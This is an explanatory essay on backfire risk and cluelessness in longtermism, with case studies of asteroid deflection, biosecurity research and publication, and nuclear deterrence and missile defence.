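# Backfire risk and the case that no longtermist intervention is robustly good

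## What it means for an intervention to backfire or to be robust

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, over thousands or millions of years, is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Its supporters reason that far more people may live in the future than live today, that those people's interests count as much as anyone's, and that some present choices affect whether and how they will live. A longtermist intervention is an action taken mainly for its expected effect on that future. The usual example is work to reduce the risk of human extinction from threats such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI systems.

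Sceptics argue that nobody is in a position to call longtermist interventions good, though they do not claim to know that the interventions do harm. They hold that each intervention could plausibly do harm as well as good, and that nobody can say how much weight the possible harms deserve. On this view, the evidence does not settle the intervention's sign, meaning whether its total expected effect is positive or negative.

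An intervention backfires when it makes things worse overall than not intervening would have, judged by its intended aim. It is robustly positive when it is better than not intervening on every reasonable way of weighing the considerations, including considerations nobody has thought of.

### Expected value and distant consequences

Longtermists usually compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) give a simple example in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*. They assumed that an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe happens about once in 500,000 years and kills 1.5 billion people, an average of 3,000 deaths a year. Tobacco at that time killed about 3 million people a year. By this measure, asteroids are a minor problem, and a critic could reasonably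 ask for money spent on asteroids to go to anti-smoking campaigns instead.

Sagan and Ostro also give the counterargument that the end of civilisation or of the species, however improbable, is a disaster of a different kind. Longtermists make this argument in terms of expected value. Extinction would kill everyone then alive and prevent every life that would have followed, so even a tiny reduction in its probability may have enormous expected value.

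Once distant consequences count, however, the unintended ones count too. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that these consequences do not fade with time. Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then reach every later point of their journeys at a slightly different time, which delays or speeds up other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who lives a different life and has different descendants. The number of people whose existence depends on the original act grows with each generation.

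The good and bad effects will not neatly cancel in fact, either. Greaves supports this with the theory of random walks. If an act has *n* independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows in proportion to the square root of *n*, so a hundred times as many effects produce a net difference about ten times as large. The help to the old lady is therefore likely to be a small part of what the act does. The problem is more pressing for a longtermist intervention, because its distant effects are the whole reason for undertaking it.

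### The example of asteroid deflection

Sagan and Ostro opposed building a system in advance to deflect asteroids from Earth, even though they put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact during the next century at one in a few thousand. Any method that can turn a threatening asteroid away can also turn a harmless one towards Earth. They judged the second task harder, but not by orders of magnitude, and cited a calculation that nuclear explosions with a total yield of about 60 megatons could steer one known asteroid, 1991 OA, into Earth in 2070. Of the hundred or so large Earth-crossing asteroids then known, only about one a century would pass close enough for this. But astronomers believed that some 2,000 existed, and with nearly all of them catalogued, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and redirect it towards Earth. Sagan and Ostro called the probabilities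 of misuse by a dictator, a religious fanatic or a careless technician "unknown but probably much higher" than the natural risk.

They advised surveying the sky now and leaving deflection until a survey found a real threat, since the warning time would probably be decades. Even the survey could do harm. A complete catalogue would help an attacker, as their own figures imply, and they worried that thousands of well-publicised near misses would create public pressure for defences against threats that did not exist.

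Both sides of this comparison have changed since 1994. Deflection is no longer hypothetical. In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately struck Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by 33 minutes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). The catalogue of near-Earth objects has also reduced the need for deflection. An article in Scientific American projected that once astronomers had found all but 80 of some 4,000 large near-Earth objects, one of the remaining 80 would hit Earth only about once in five million years.

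The risk of misuse may also be smaller than Sagan and Ostro feared. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a report by the philanthropic advisory organisation Founders Pledge, traces the worry to a 1964 book and concludes that it is overstated. A defender only has to make the asteroid miss, whereas an attacker has to hit one small target. The asteroid would be visible for the months or longer it took to arrive, and the defender could deflect it again. Anyone with the resources to move a large asteroid could also obtain cheaper means of mass destruction. These are good reasons to discount the danger in the near term. The report accepts that the danger could grow if people settle other planets, because a colony on Mars could bombard Earth without suffering the consequences, although it expects such a colony to have better weapons. A longtermist also has to consider that later period,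 for which any estimate of the risk rests on guesses about societies that do not exist.

### Three ways to fail

An intervention can achieve its goal and still fail to do good, because the goal itself is not good. If a deflection system saves humanity, the value of that depends on what humanity then does to itself and to other beings for as long as it lasts. The sceptics question most people's assumption that survival is better, and they raise the same doubt about other goals. Anthony DiGiovanni, their best-known current representative, doubts that anyone can say whether human colonisation of space would be better than colonisation by misaligned AI (AI systems whose aims conflict with human ones).

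An intervention with a good goal can also fail to advance it. A push that makes an asteroid miss Earth may send it through a gravitational keyhole, a small region of space near Earth from which its orbit leads back to an impact years later. That would "render the initial deflection moot", says Rahil Makadia, who studies the problem, in the University of Illinois' *Learning from DART to protect the world from future near-Earth object impacts*. Engineers cannot rule this out by calculation alone, because the debris thrown off by the impact gives the asteroid an extra kick of uncertain size and direction. *Keyhole-Based Site Selection for Kinetic Impact Deflection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (Makadia, Chesley and colleagues, 2025) proposes taking keyholes into account when choosing where to hit the asteroid. Universe Today's *One Wrong Hit Could Send an Asteroid on a Collision Course* describes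 the resulting maps, which show how likely a hit at each point on the surface is to send the asteroid through a keyhole. A deflection that only delays an impact is a failure but not a backfire, which would require the push to make things worse, for example by putting a harmless asteroid on a collision course.

Finally, the action can succeed while its side effects outweigh the gain. A deflection that falls short moves the point of impact across the Earth's surface, towards people who were never in danger. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021), a study of law and policy in asteroid emergencies, discusses this as the "Real Deflection Dilemma" and notes that a state might then have to choose between an industrial region and a densely populated one. Misuse does the same harm however one describes the aim, but it counts as a side effect if the aim is to prevent natural impacts,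 and works directly against the aim if that is to have fewer impacts of any kind.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, sorts these failures under two conditions, a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. Outcome robustness means that the intended state of the world is better, whatever else turns out to be true. Implementation robustness means that the action moves the world towards that state without side effects that outweigh the gain. A bad goal violates outcome robustness, while ineffective action and excessive side effects both violate implementation robustness. DiGiovanni's examples of failed implementation come from AI safety work, which might make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk it is meant to reduce, or might raise the risk of a war between great powers.

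He warns that people easily establish one condition and assume the other. For example, almost everyone agrees that an asteroid impact would be terrible, but that does not settle whether anyone should build technology that can move asteroids.

### Two senses of "robust"

People often call a conclusion robust when all the estimates fall within a narrow range above zero. The sceptics instead call a verdict robust if it does not depend on arbitrary choices about how to treat considerations that nobody knows about or can weigh.

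A rough calculation about asteroid deflection shows the difference. Suppose that an impact is equally bad whether its cause is natural or human, and that a deflection system would remove the whole natural risk, which Sagan and Ostro at one point give as 1 in 5,000 for the century. The system is then worth having only if it adds a risk of misuse below 1 in 5,000. Suppose also that a panel's estimates of that added risk all lie between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000. The range is narrow, and every member finds the system beneficial. But there are no past asteroid attacks from which to estimate a frequency, and the panel has not allowed for dangers it did not think of. If equally defensible assumptions would put the added risk at 1 in 1,000, the panel's verdict is not robust in the sceptics' sense.

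A verdict can be robust even when the range of possible effects includes zero. A good clinical trial may leave open effects from slight harm to large benefit, and still give a reasoned way to weigh them and conclude that patients should take the drug. The sceptics are therefore not asking for certainty, and it does not answer them to say that everyone already knew the estimates were uncertain. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, holds that a comparison stops being robust when it starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of a coarse picture.

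### From Lenman to DiGiovanni

The philosophical debate goes back to James Lenman, who argued in 2000 that unforeseeable consequences are a serious problem for consequentialism, the theory that acts should be judged by their consequences alone. The natural reply is that such consequences make no difference to an act's *expected* value. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help her does, so the two possible effects cancel exactly.

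Lenman rejected this answer because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should be given equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The rule can give contradictory results, depending on how the possibilities are divided. If a book's colour is unknown, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, but dividing them into *n* colours gives it one in *n*. Greaves concedes that the unrestricted rule is false and that nobody has yet stated the right restriction. She argues that some restricted version must still hold, because without one we would have no basis for expecting an unfamiliar coin to land heads half the time, or for drawing conclusions from a medical trial.

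She calls symmetrical cases like this simple cluelessness, where the effects are unforeseeable and there is no reason to expect them to go in either direction. *On the sensitivity of Apophis' 2029 Earth approach to small asteroid impacts* (2024) provides another asteroid example. It examines what would happen if a small asteroid struck Apophis, a larger one due to pass Earth in 2029. The collision could push Apophis towards a keyhole or away from one, depending on its direction, and neither result is more likely than the other. Someone who knew only that a collision might happen would have no reason to expect it to raise the risk rather than lower it.

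In complex cluelessness, by contrast, Greaves says we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference cannot make them cancel. The case for and against a deflection system in 1994 had the same structure.

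Greaves tentatively suggests that people in this position should have imprecise credences (degrees of belief represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single one). She leaves open the possibility that a rational person should settle on one number and act on it. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen combined imprecise credences with the maximality rule, which ranks one option above another only if it is better under every function in the set. He concluded that long-run consequences may give no reason to prefer even a highly effective malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children.

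DiGiovanni makes unawareness central to the argument. Greaves's bednet example involves arguments that people can state but cannot weigh. DiGiovanni adds outcomes that nobody has conceived of, or that people have conceived of only in coarse outline, and he groups the entirely unconceived ones under a "catch-all" hypothesis. This makes the scepticism harder to answer by research, because a report can examine only dangers that someone has thought of, as Founders Pledge did with the danger of asteroid weapons, which Sagan and others had already described.

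### The argument in four steps

DiGiovanni's 2026 restatement has three premises and a conclusion. Applied to longtermist interventions, it runs as follows.

1. To prefer an intervention to not intervening on grounds of its impartial consequences, one needs reason to expect that its total consequences, everywhere and for all time, are better. It is not enough that the intervention seems good or follows a sensible rule of thumb.
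2. If one's understanding of those consequences is coarse enough, there is no reason to expect the total to be better, worse or exactly equal. Intervening and not intervening are then incomparable.
3. For every longtermist intervention, our understanding is in fact that coarse, because of unawareness if nothing else.
4. Therefore no longtermist intervention is robustly positive, and impartial consequences give no reason to prefer any of them to not intervening.

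The first step sets a standard for justification, the second concerns what follows from a lack of knowledge, and only the third is a claim about what people actually know. A long list of ways interventions might go wrong supports the third step but not the other two. Someone could accept every item on the list and still hold that a careful best guess is a good enough reason to act. DiGiovanni expects the most useful criticism to concern the first step and the part of the second that rules out best guesses, which he regards as less explored than the rest.

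Which step a critic rejects also affects what they should do in practice. According to DiGiovanni, critics who think it legitimate to set aside effects they are clueless about should arguably turn to causes with nearer-term benefits, while those who think best guesses are always available should look for the interventions that come out best after weighing as many remote and speculative considerations as possible.

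The conclusion is broader than it may sound, because DiGiovanni applies it to any pair of actions. If the comparison includes all consequences, bednets are as much in question as AI safety. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, since "incomparable" does not mean "harmful". The argument gives a government no reason either to build the deflection system or to refrain from building it.

The argument applies only to impartial consequences, meaning effects on everyone's welfare, weighted equally wherever and whenever they live, and to other values with a similarly broad scope. It therefore does not imply that nothing matters. DiGiovanni points out that a rule against dishonesty or the virtue of compassion can still guide a person who has no idea how their actions will affect the universe as a whole.

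## How work against biological catastrophe can increase the danger

Many longtermists count engineered pandemics among the most serious threats to human survival. People trying to prevent them warn governments about biological weapons, develop vaccines and treatments, study how viruses might become more dangerous, and urge scientists to abandon hazardous projects. Like asteroid deflection, this work could help cause the disaster it aims to prevent. The evidence is better than for asteroid deflection because there have been biological attacks, laboratory accidents and failed weapons programmes.

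### Warnings that interest attackers

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Even a public warning with no technical detail may draw a hostile group's attention to a weapon it had overlooked, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Publicity about the dangers of AI raises a similar worry.

The usual example comes from al-Qaeda. In late 2001 a Wall Street Journal reporter bought two computers in Kabul. One held memos about the group's chemical and biological weapons programme, and a US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used that computer (Taipei Times, 2002). In a message of April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, wrote that despite the extreme danger of these weapons, the group had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by often voicing concern that they were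 simple to make. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington.

The message is weaker evidence than it looks. George Tenet, who headed the CIA at the time, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, rather than to the warnings. Al-Qaeda's programme also achieved very little. It started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain, and the group abandoned its laboratory when the US-led coalition invaded Afghanistan. The claim that such weapons were easy to make was wrong. Pita and Gunaratna point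 out that even the American and Soviet state programmes ran into serious difficulties.

It is therefore hard to say whether the warnings did harm overall. They may have led al-Qaeda to seek a weapon that could have killed very large numbers of people. They may also have led it to waste effort that would otherwise have gone into bombs, and they gave governments a reason to prepare. The case suggests that people who issue warnings should not exaggerate how easy an attack would be, since the supposed ease was part of what attracted al-Qaeda.

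### Biodefence and the anthrax letters

Defensive research requires people who can handle dangerous organisms, and one of them may carry out an attack. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to addresses in New York and Washington. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had made and sent the spores alone. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so the case never went to trial.

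A US National Research Council committee reviewed the FBI's science. Its chair, Alice Gast, said the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated", the Associated Press (2011) reported. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's (2011) summary, the committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not contradict the FBI's view that Ivins was responsible, and the FBI replied that it had also relied on conventional detective work. The letters are therefore a probable but unproven example of a backfire.

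Even if the FBI was right, one murderer does not show that biodefence does more harm than good. The same research produces vaccines and treatments that would save lives in an attack or a natural outbreak. Al-Qaeda's experience also suggests that few trained scientists are willing to help terrorists. Pita and Gunaratna describe how it repeatedly failed to recruit Pakistani and Indonesian scientists with access to collections of microbes. One scientist it approached at an Indonesian institute refused to cooperate.

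Successful biodefence programmes train more people, and a single person with the right training might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The United States greatly expanded its biodefence research after the 2001 anthrax letters. That expansion may have made the country much safer against outside attackers while increasing the number of insiders who could carry out an attack.

### Research to anticipate pandemics

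Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other infectious agent in a way that may, for example, make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Its supporters hope to learn which natural viruses could start a pandemic, so they can prepare vaccines and treatments in advance. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from the laboratory and start a pandemic.

The dispute became public in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Researchers then voluntarily halted such work until early 2013 (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). Anthony Fauci, who headed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, argued in 2012 that the benefits outweighed the risks. He thought a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature and saw the research as a way to stay ahead of it. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon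 Wain-Hobson objects that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis by then, and that the assessment the government later commissioned dealt mainly with risks. He adds that a coronavirus caused the next pandemic, so the bird flu experiments had not helped anyone predict it.

Scientists have since published estimates of the accident risk, but these differ enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work on such flu viruses in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. They multiplied the recorded rate of laboratory infections by the chance that one infection would spread out of control. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had done one of the bird flu experiments, replied in 2015 that average rates did not apply to a laboratory with his precautions, and calculated that a pandemic would occur less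 than once in 33 billion years.

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Fouchier was right that good precautions should lower the estimate. But a figure as small as his is reliable only if nothing outside the calculation can go wrong, and the chance that he overlooked something is surely greater than one in 33 billion. The benefits are even harder to quantify, because they depend on whether the experiments lead to a vaccine or an early warning that other research would not have provided.

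US policy has moved towards the critics. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and to write new rules. Lipsitch gave the order cautious support, while other experts worried that its vague wording would stop useful and fairly safe studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The deadlines passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) noted. Meanwhile, agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

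The July 2026 *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* bars agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible agent, if the result could seriously damage society. An independent body must review borderline projects, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The rules are due to take effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

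A ban can also backfire. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, although ASM (2026) supports "a robust oversight process". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, as saying that agencies could apply the rules in ways that ranged from "too permissive to too restrictive". The government also doesn't require review of experiments whose dangerous outcome experts would consider possible but highly unlikely. This keeps the system workable, but longtermists are concerned precisely with small chances of global catastrophe.

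### The warning about mirror bacteria

Sometimes the intervention is a publication. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life. They feared that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread without natural checks. They thought nobody could make one for at least a decade, and they asked scientists not to try and funders not to pay for it.

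Before the warning, few people outside a small research field had heard of mirror bacteria. Afterwards, any hostile government or group could read that leading biologists considered them a possible threat to life on Earth. Al-Zawahiri's message illustrates the same kind of attention hazard, but mirror bacteria are potentially a much worse weapon.

The case for publishing was nevertheless strong. The people closest to making mirror bacteria were academic scientists with peaceful aims, and they could hardly decide to stop without knowing why they should. One signatory, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up. A private warning would have reached fewer such scientists, and outside experts could not have checked its reasoning. Nobody would be able to build the organism for a long time, so governments also had time to act before an attacker could.

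The US government has since acted on the warning. Its 2026 policy includes the creation of mirror organisms in the ban on federal funding. Wain-Hobson welcomes this in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* as in line with what many of the signatories wanted. 虎嗅网 reported that no government has yet passed a law against such research and that scientists disagree about a ban. The early results favour publication, since at least one project has stopped and a major funder has withdrawn. But those who have stopped were never likely to use mirror bacteria as a weapon, and if the warning has interested someone who would, the evidence may not appear for decades.

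### How much information helps a novice

The danger of publishing depends partly on what an untrained person can do with information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, from three leading companies, with the companies' safety filters turned off. For eight weeks, participants worked in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus. They received safety training and a short course on using LLMs, but no scientific instructions.

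Only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

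Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with LLMs got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

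The trial shows that most novices will fail even with public information, a stocked laboratory and two months to work, which supports the view that a general warning gives an attacker little practical help. It does not compare having information with having none, because both groups had the internet. Real attackers would also have to set up a laboratory and combine the tasks into one process, which the participants did not have to do. But they could recruit people with more training and keep trying for years.

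The result is also weak evidence about better AI systems. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations and found that the LLMs often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Both bad advice and a lack of hands-on skill therefore held participants back, so more accurate models might help novices more. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate.

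### What anyone can estimate or control

Accidents are the easiest of these dangers to estimate, because they happen often enough to count. US institutions already report serious accidents in genetic engineering research to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A draft policy that NIH (2026) published in August would also require them to report incidents involving unmodified organisms that cause human disease. Better records would improve estimates of how often laboratory workers become infected, but estimating the chance that one infection leads to a pandemic would still require models.

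The anthrax letters are one probable case of an attack by an insider, which is a poor basis for estimating the chance of an attack that kills millions. Attention hazards lack even a comparable starting point. Nobody has a list of the groups that heard a warning and ignored it, or of the attacks that did not happen because a warning led to better defences. These gaps support the sceptics, because an accurate accident rate cannot show whether an intervention does more good than harm if it also has large effects through insider attacks and attention hazards.

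Rules on disclosure can reduce some of the risk. The US government now counts information hazards among the harms that researchers must consider, and a project's safety plan may include alerting journals before submitting a paper. But the government asks journals only to "consider" a stricter review, and no rule can withdraw what is already public, such as the books and scientific journals from which al-Zawahiri learned about biological weapons. Secrecy also leaves hazardous knowledge with insiders, who may include the next attacker, and makes it harder for outside scientists to spot errors or develop defences.

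Funding bans may likewise move dangerous work elsewhere instead of ending it. Universities and companies that receive federal life-science money must report any gain-of-function research they pay for from other sources. The government only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight, so it might never learn that a banned project had moved to one of them.

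## How work against nuclear war can increase the danger

Nuclear-armed states have confronted each other since 1949, and political scientists have counted their clashes, so there is more evidence about nuclear war than about engineered pandemics. People trying to prevent nuclear war have protected arsenals against surprise attack, built missile defences, campaigned for disarmament and added safeguards against accidents. Such measures can change both how often countries clash and how likely a clash is to turn nuclear, and one change may raise the risk of nuclear war while the other lowers it.

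### The stability-instability paradox

Suppose two hostile countries could each destroy the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Any border clash is extremely dangerous, because each country has a reason to strike before it loses its own weapons and knows that the other has the same reason. Both therefore avoid small clashes. Now suppose both put their missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find. Neither gains much by striking first, since the other could still retaliate. A clash is now less likely to end in nuclear war, so a leader who wants disputed territory may be more willing to start a fight over it.

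Making a war less likely to turn nuclear can make conventional war more likely. Scholars usually credit this idea, the stability-instability paradox, to a 1965 essay by Glenn Snyder. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, an unpublished draft by Kroenig and Trager (2015), models it as a game. Each of two states chooses whether to start a conventional war, and if either does, both simultaneously choose whether to launch nuclear weapons. When one state could win by striking first, both expect any war to turn nuclear, so neither starts one. As the advantage of striking first shrinks, conventional war becomes more likely.

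Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that other models give the opposite result. If a war can slide into a nuclear exchange without anyone choosing it, the danger may stop the country with the stronger army from using its full strength, which makes a limited attack more attractive to a weaker rival. According to *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021), Robert Powell explains Pakistan's behaviour towards India this way. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether safer arsenals lead to more small wars or fewer.

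India and Pakistan are also the most commonly used real example of the paradox. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil in Kashmir, and India drove them back without widening the war. Paul Kapur cites an Indian army chief who attributed this restraint to concern for world opinion. Sumit Ganguly thinks that explanation implausible and infers that India feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle the matter. India's restraint has also varied, and Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* describes India as raising the intensity of its response in the crises between 2016 and 2025. Michael Cohen argues that the paradox explains South Asia but does not lead countries to keep challenging their rivals in the long run.

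### What the statistical tests found

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested the idea on pairs of countries from around the world, using a standard dataset of military disputes that includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. He found that the odds of war dropped when both countries had nuclear weapons, but that such pairs took more risks in less intense disputes, which seemed to support both halves of the paradox.

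Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed his data in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). The earlier work had implied that two nuclear-armed countries were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other. Bell and Miller (2013) attributed this to a computational error that had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Using methods they considered better, they found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. The increase in small clashes also disappeared once they allowed for how often each pair had clashed before acquiring the weapons. Countries often build nuclear weapons when they already have a dangerous enemy, so an old rivalry can explain both the weapons and the clashes.

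A statistically insignificant result does not show that there is no effect, and the evidence here is thin. Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010 contain 44 nuclear-armed pairs, with 1,115 yearly observations, compared with 513,622 for pairs with no nuclear weapons. On their conflict scale of 0 to 6, the nuclear pairs average 0.25 and the non-nuclear pairs 0.01. The two groups differ in more than their weapons, so this gap is weaker support for the paradox than it seems. Most of the non-nuclear pairs resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about, while the nuclear pairs include allies such as Britain and France.

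Bailo and Goldsmith therefore studied three rivalries separately. For each, they combined other pairs of countries into an artificial pair whose record of conflict resembled the real pair's until both rivals had nuclear weapons. They then checked whether the real pair clashed more than the artificial one afterwards. India and Pakistan clashed more, but China and India did not, and neither did the United States and North Korea, although there were few years of North Korean data.

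The dispute continues. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier researchers overlooked indirect conflict. Using a new measure of it, they find that nuclear-armed pairs are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. The underlying records are also in doubt. Gibler, Miller and Little, in *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*, recommended dropping 251 cases, over a tenth of the dataset. The dataset's managers replied in *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset* that when they repeated two published studies with the proposed corrections, few of the main findings changed.

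These researchers all ask what happens when countries have nuclear weapons, but someone who wants to make existing arsenals more secure needs to know what happens when nuclear-armed countries become less vulnerable to a first strike. Kroenig and Trager tested something closer to this. They looked only at pairs of nuclear-armed countries between 1950 and 1992, which had 46 disputes. Their simplest measure counted a pair as stable if each country could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's territory. Moving from instability to stability was associated with a 950% increase in the probability of a dispute. This result needs confirmation before anyone relies on it, because the effect is so large and the disputes are so few.

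Even with decades of records and an outcome they could count, these researchers still disagree about whether the effect on small conflicts is positive, negative or negligible. Much of the disagreement is about which countries make a fair comparison, and more data of the same kind would not resolve that. The same problem affects policy advice. Bailo and Goldsmith (2022), in *Ignore the Paradox*, point out that experts on the war in Ukraine have used the theory both to reassure people about escalation and to warn of a wider war.

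### How many more crises would cancel the benefit

Even without knowing how much a measure emboldens leaders, one can calculate how large that effect would have to be to make the measure harmful. In a hypothetical example, two rivals have 10 crises a century, each with a 2% chance of becoming a nuclear war. The expected number of nuclear wars is 10 × 0.02, or 0.2 a century. A new measure halves the chance of escalation to 1% but makes leaders more willing to risk a crisis.

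| Crises per century after the measure | Increase in crises | Expected nuclear wars per century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 15 | 50% | 0.15 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 25 | 150% | 0.25 |

The measure reduces the expected number of nuclear wars if the number of crises rises by less than 100%, and backfires if it rises by more. This threshold doesn't depend on the starting figures, because halving the risk per crisis always offsets doubling the number of crises.

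The threshold is lower for someone who also counts the harm done by the crises themselves. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people and each crisis kills 1 million in conventional fighting. The expected deaths per crisis are then 3 million before the measure (2 million from nuclear war and 1 million from conventional fighting) and 2 million after it, so a 50% increase in the number of crises cancels the benefit. A government would have to count the conventional deaths, though a longtermist concerned only with human extinction might ignore them.

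The published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. If Bell and Miller are right that there is no detectable increase in small clashes, the measure in the example cuts the risk by about half. A 950% increase, as in Kroenig and Trager, would mean 10.5 times as many crises and more than five times the risk. To reduce the risk despite such an increase, a measure would have to cut the chance of escalation by more than 90%. Secure arsenals might do that, especially as many of the disputes in the data are only threats, but nobody has measured whether they do.

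The example also assumes that crises stay equally severe. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* develops a model in which countries' conventional forces affect how long a war lasts, and so how likely it is to cause an accidental nuclear exchange. A measure that lengthened wars could therefore backfire even if the number of wars stayed the same.

### Missile defence

A missile defence could save millions of lives in an attack and might discourage a small one, but it can also alarm a rival. Stopping hundreds of missiles at once is very hard, but a country that struck first might destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and have to stop only the few that survived. A rival that fears this can build more missiles, or prepare to fire them at the first warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. In Kroenig and Trager's game-theory model, a defence good enough to encourage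 a first strike makes conventional wars rarer but more likely to turn nuclear, which is the opposite of the effect submarines have.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States withdrew in 2002, but it designed its later homeland defences for small attacks from countries such as North Korea, and relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious system, now called Golden Dome, to defend against those two countries as well. The plans include interceptors in orbit. Trump estimated in May 2025 that the system would cost $175 billion.

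Russia and China called the project destabilising in a joint statement that month. Russia announced in October 2025 that it had tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, both of which could evade such defences. China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030.

Golden Dome doesn't explain all of this, since President Putin unveiled both Russian weapons in 2018 and China's build-up also began before Trump's order. Putin presented his new weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal of 2002, which suggests that defences provoke a response over time. But governments have a motive to blame a rival for weapons they wanted anyway. The stronger reason to expect a build-up is that defending costs much more than attacking. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that the United States would need about 16,000 orbiting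 interceptors to try to stop a rapid salvo of ten North Korean missiles.

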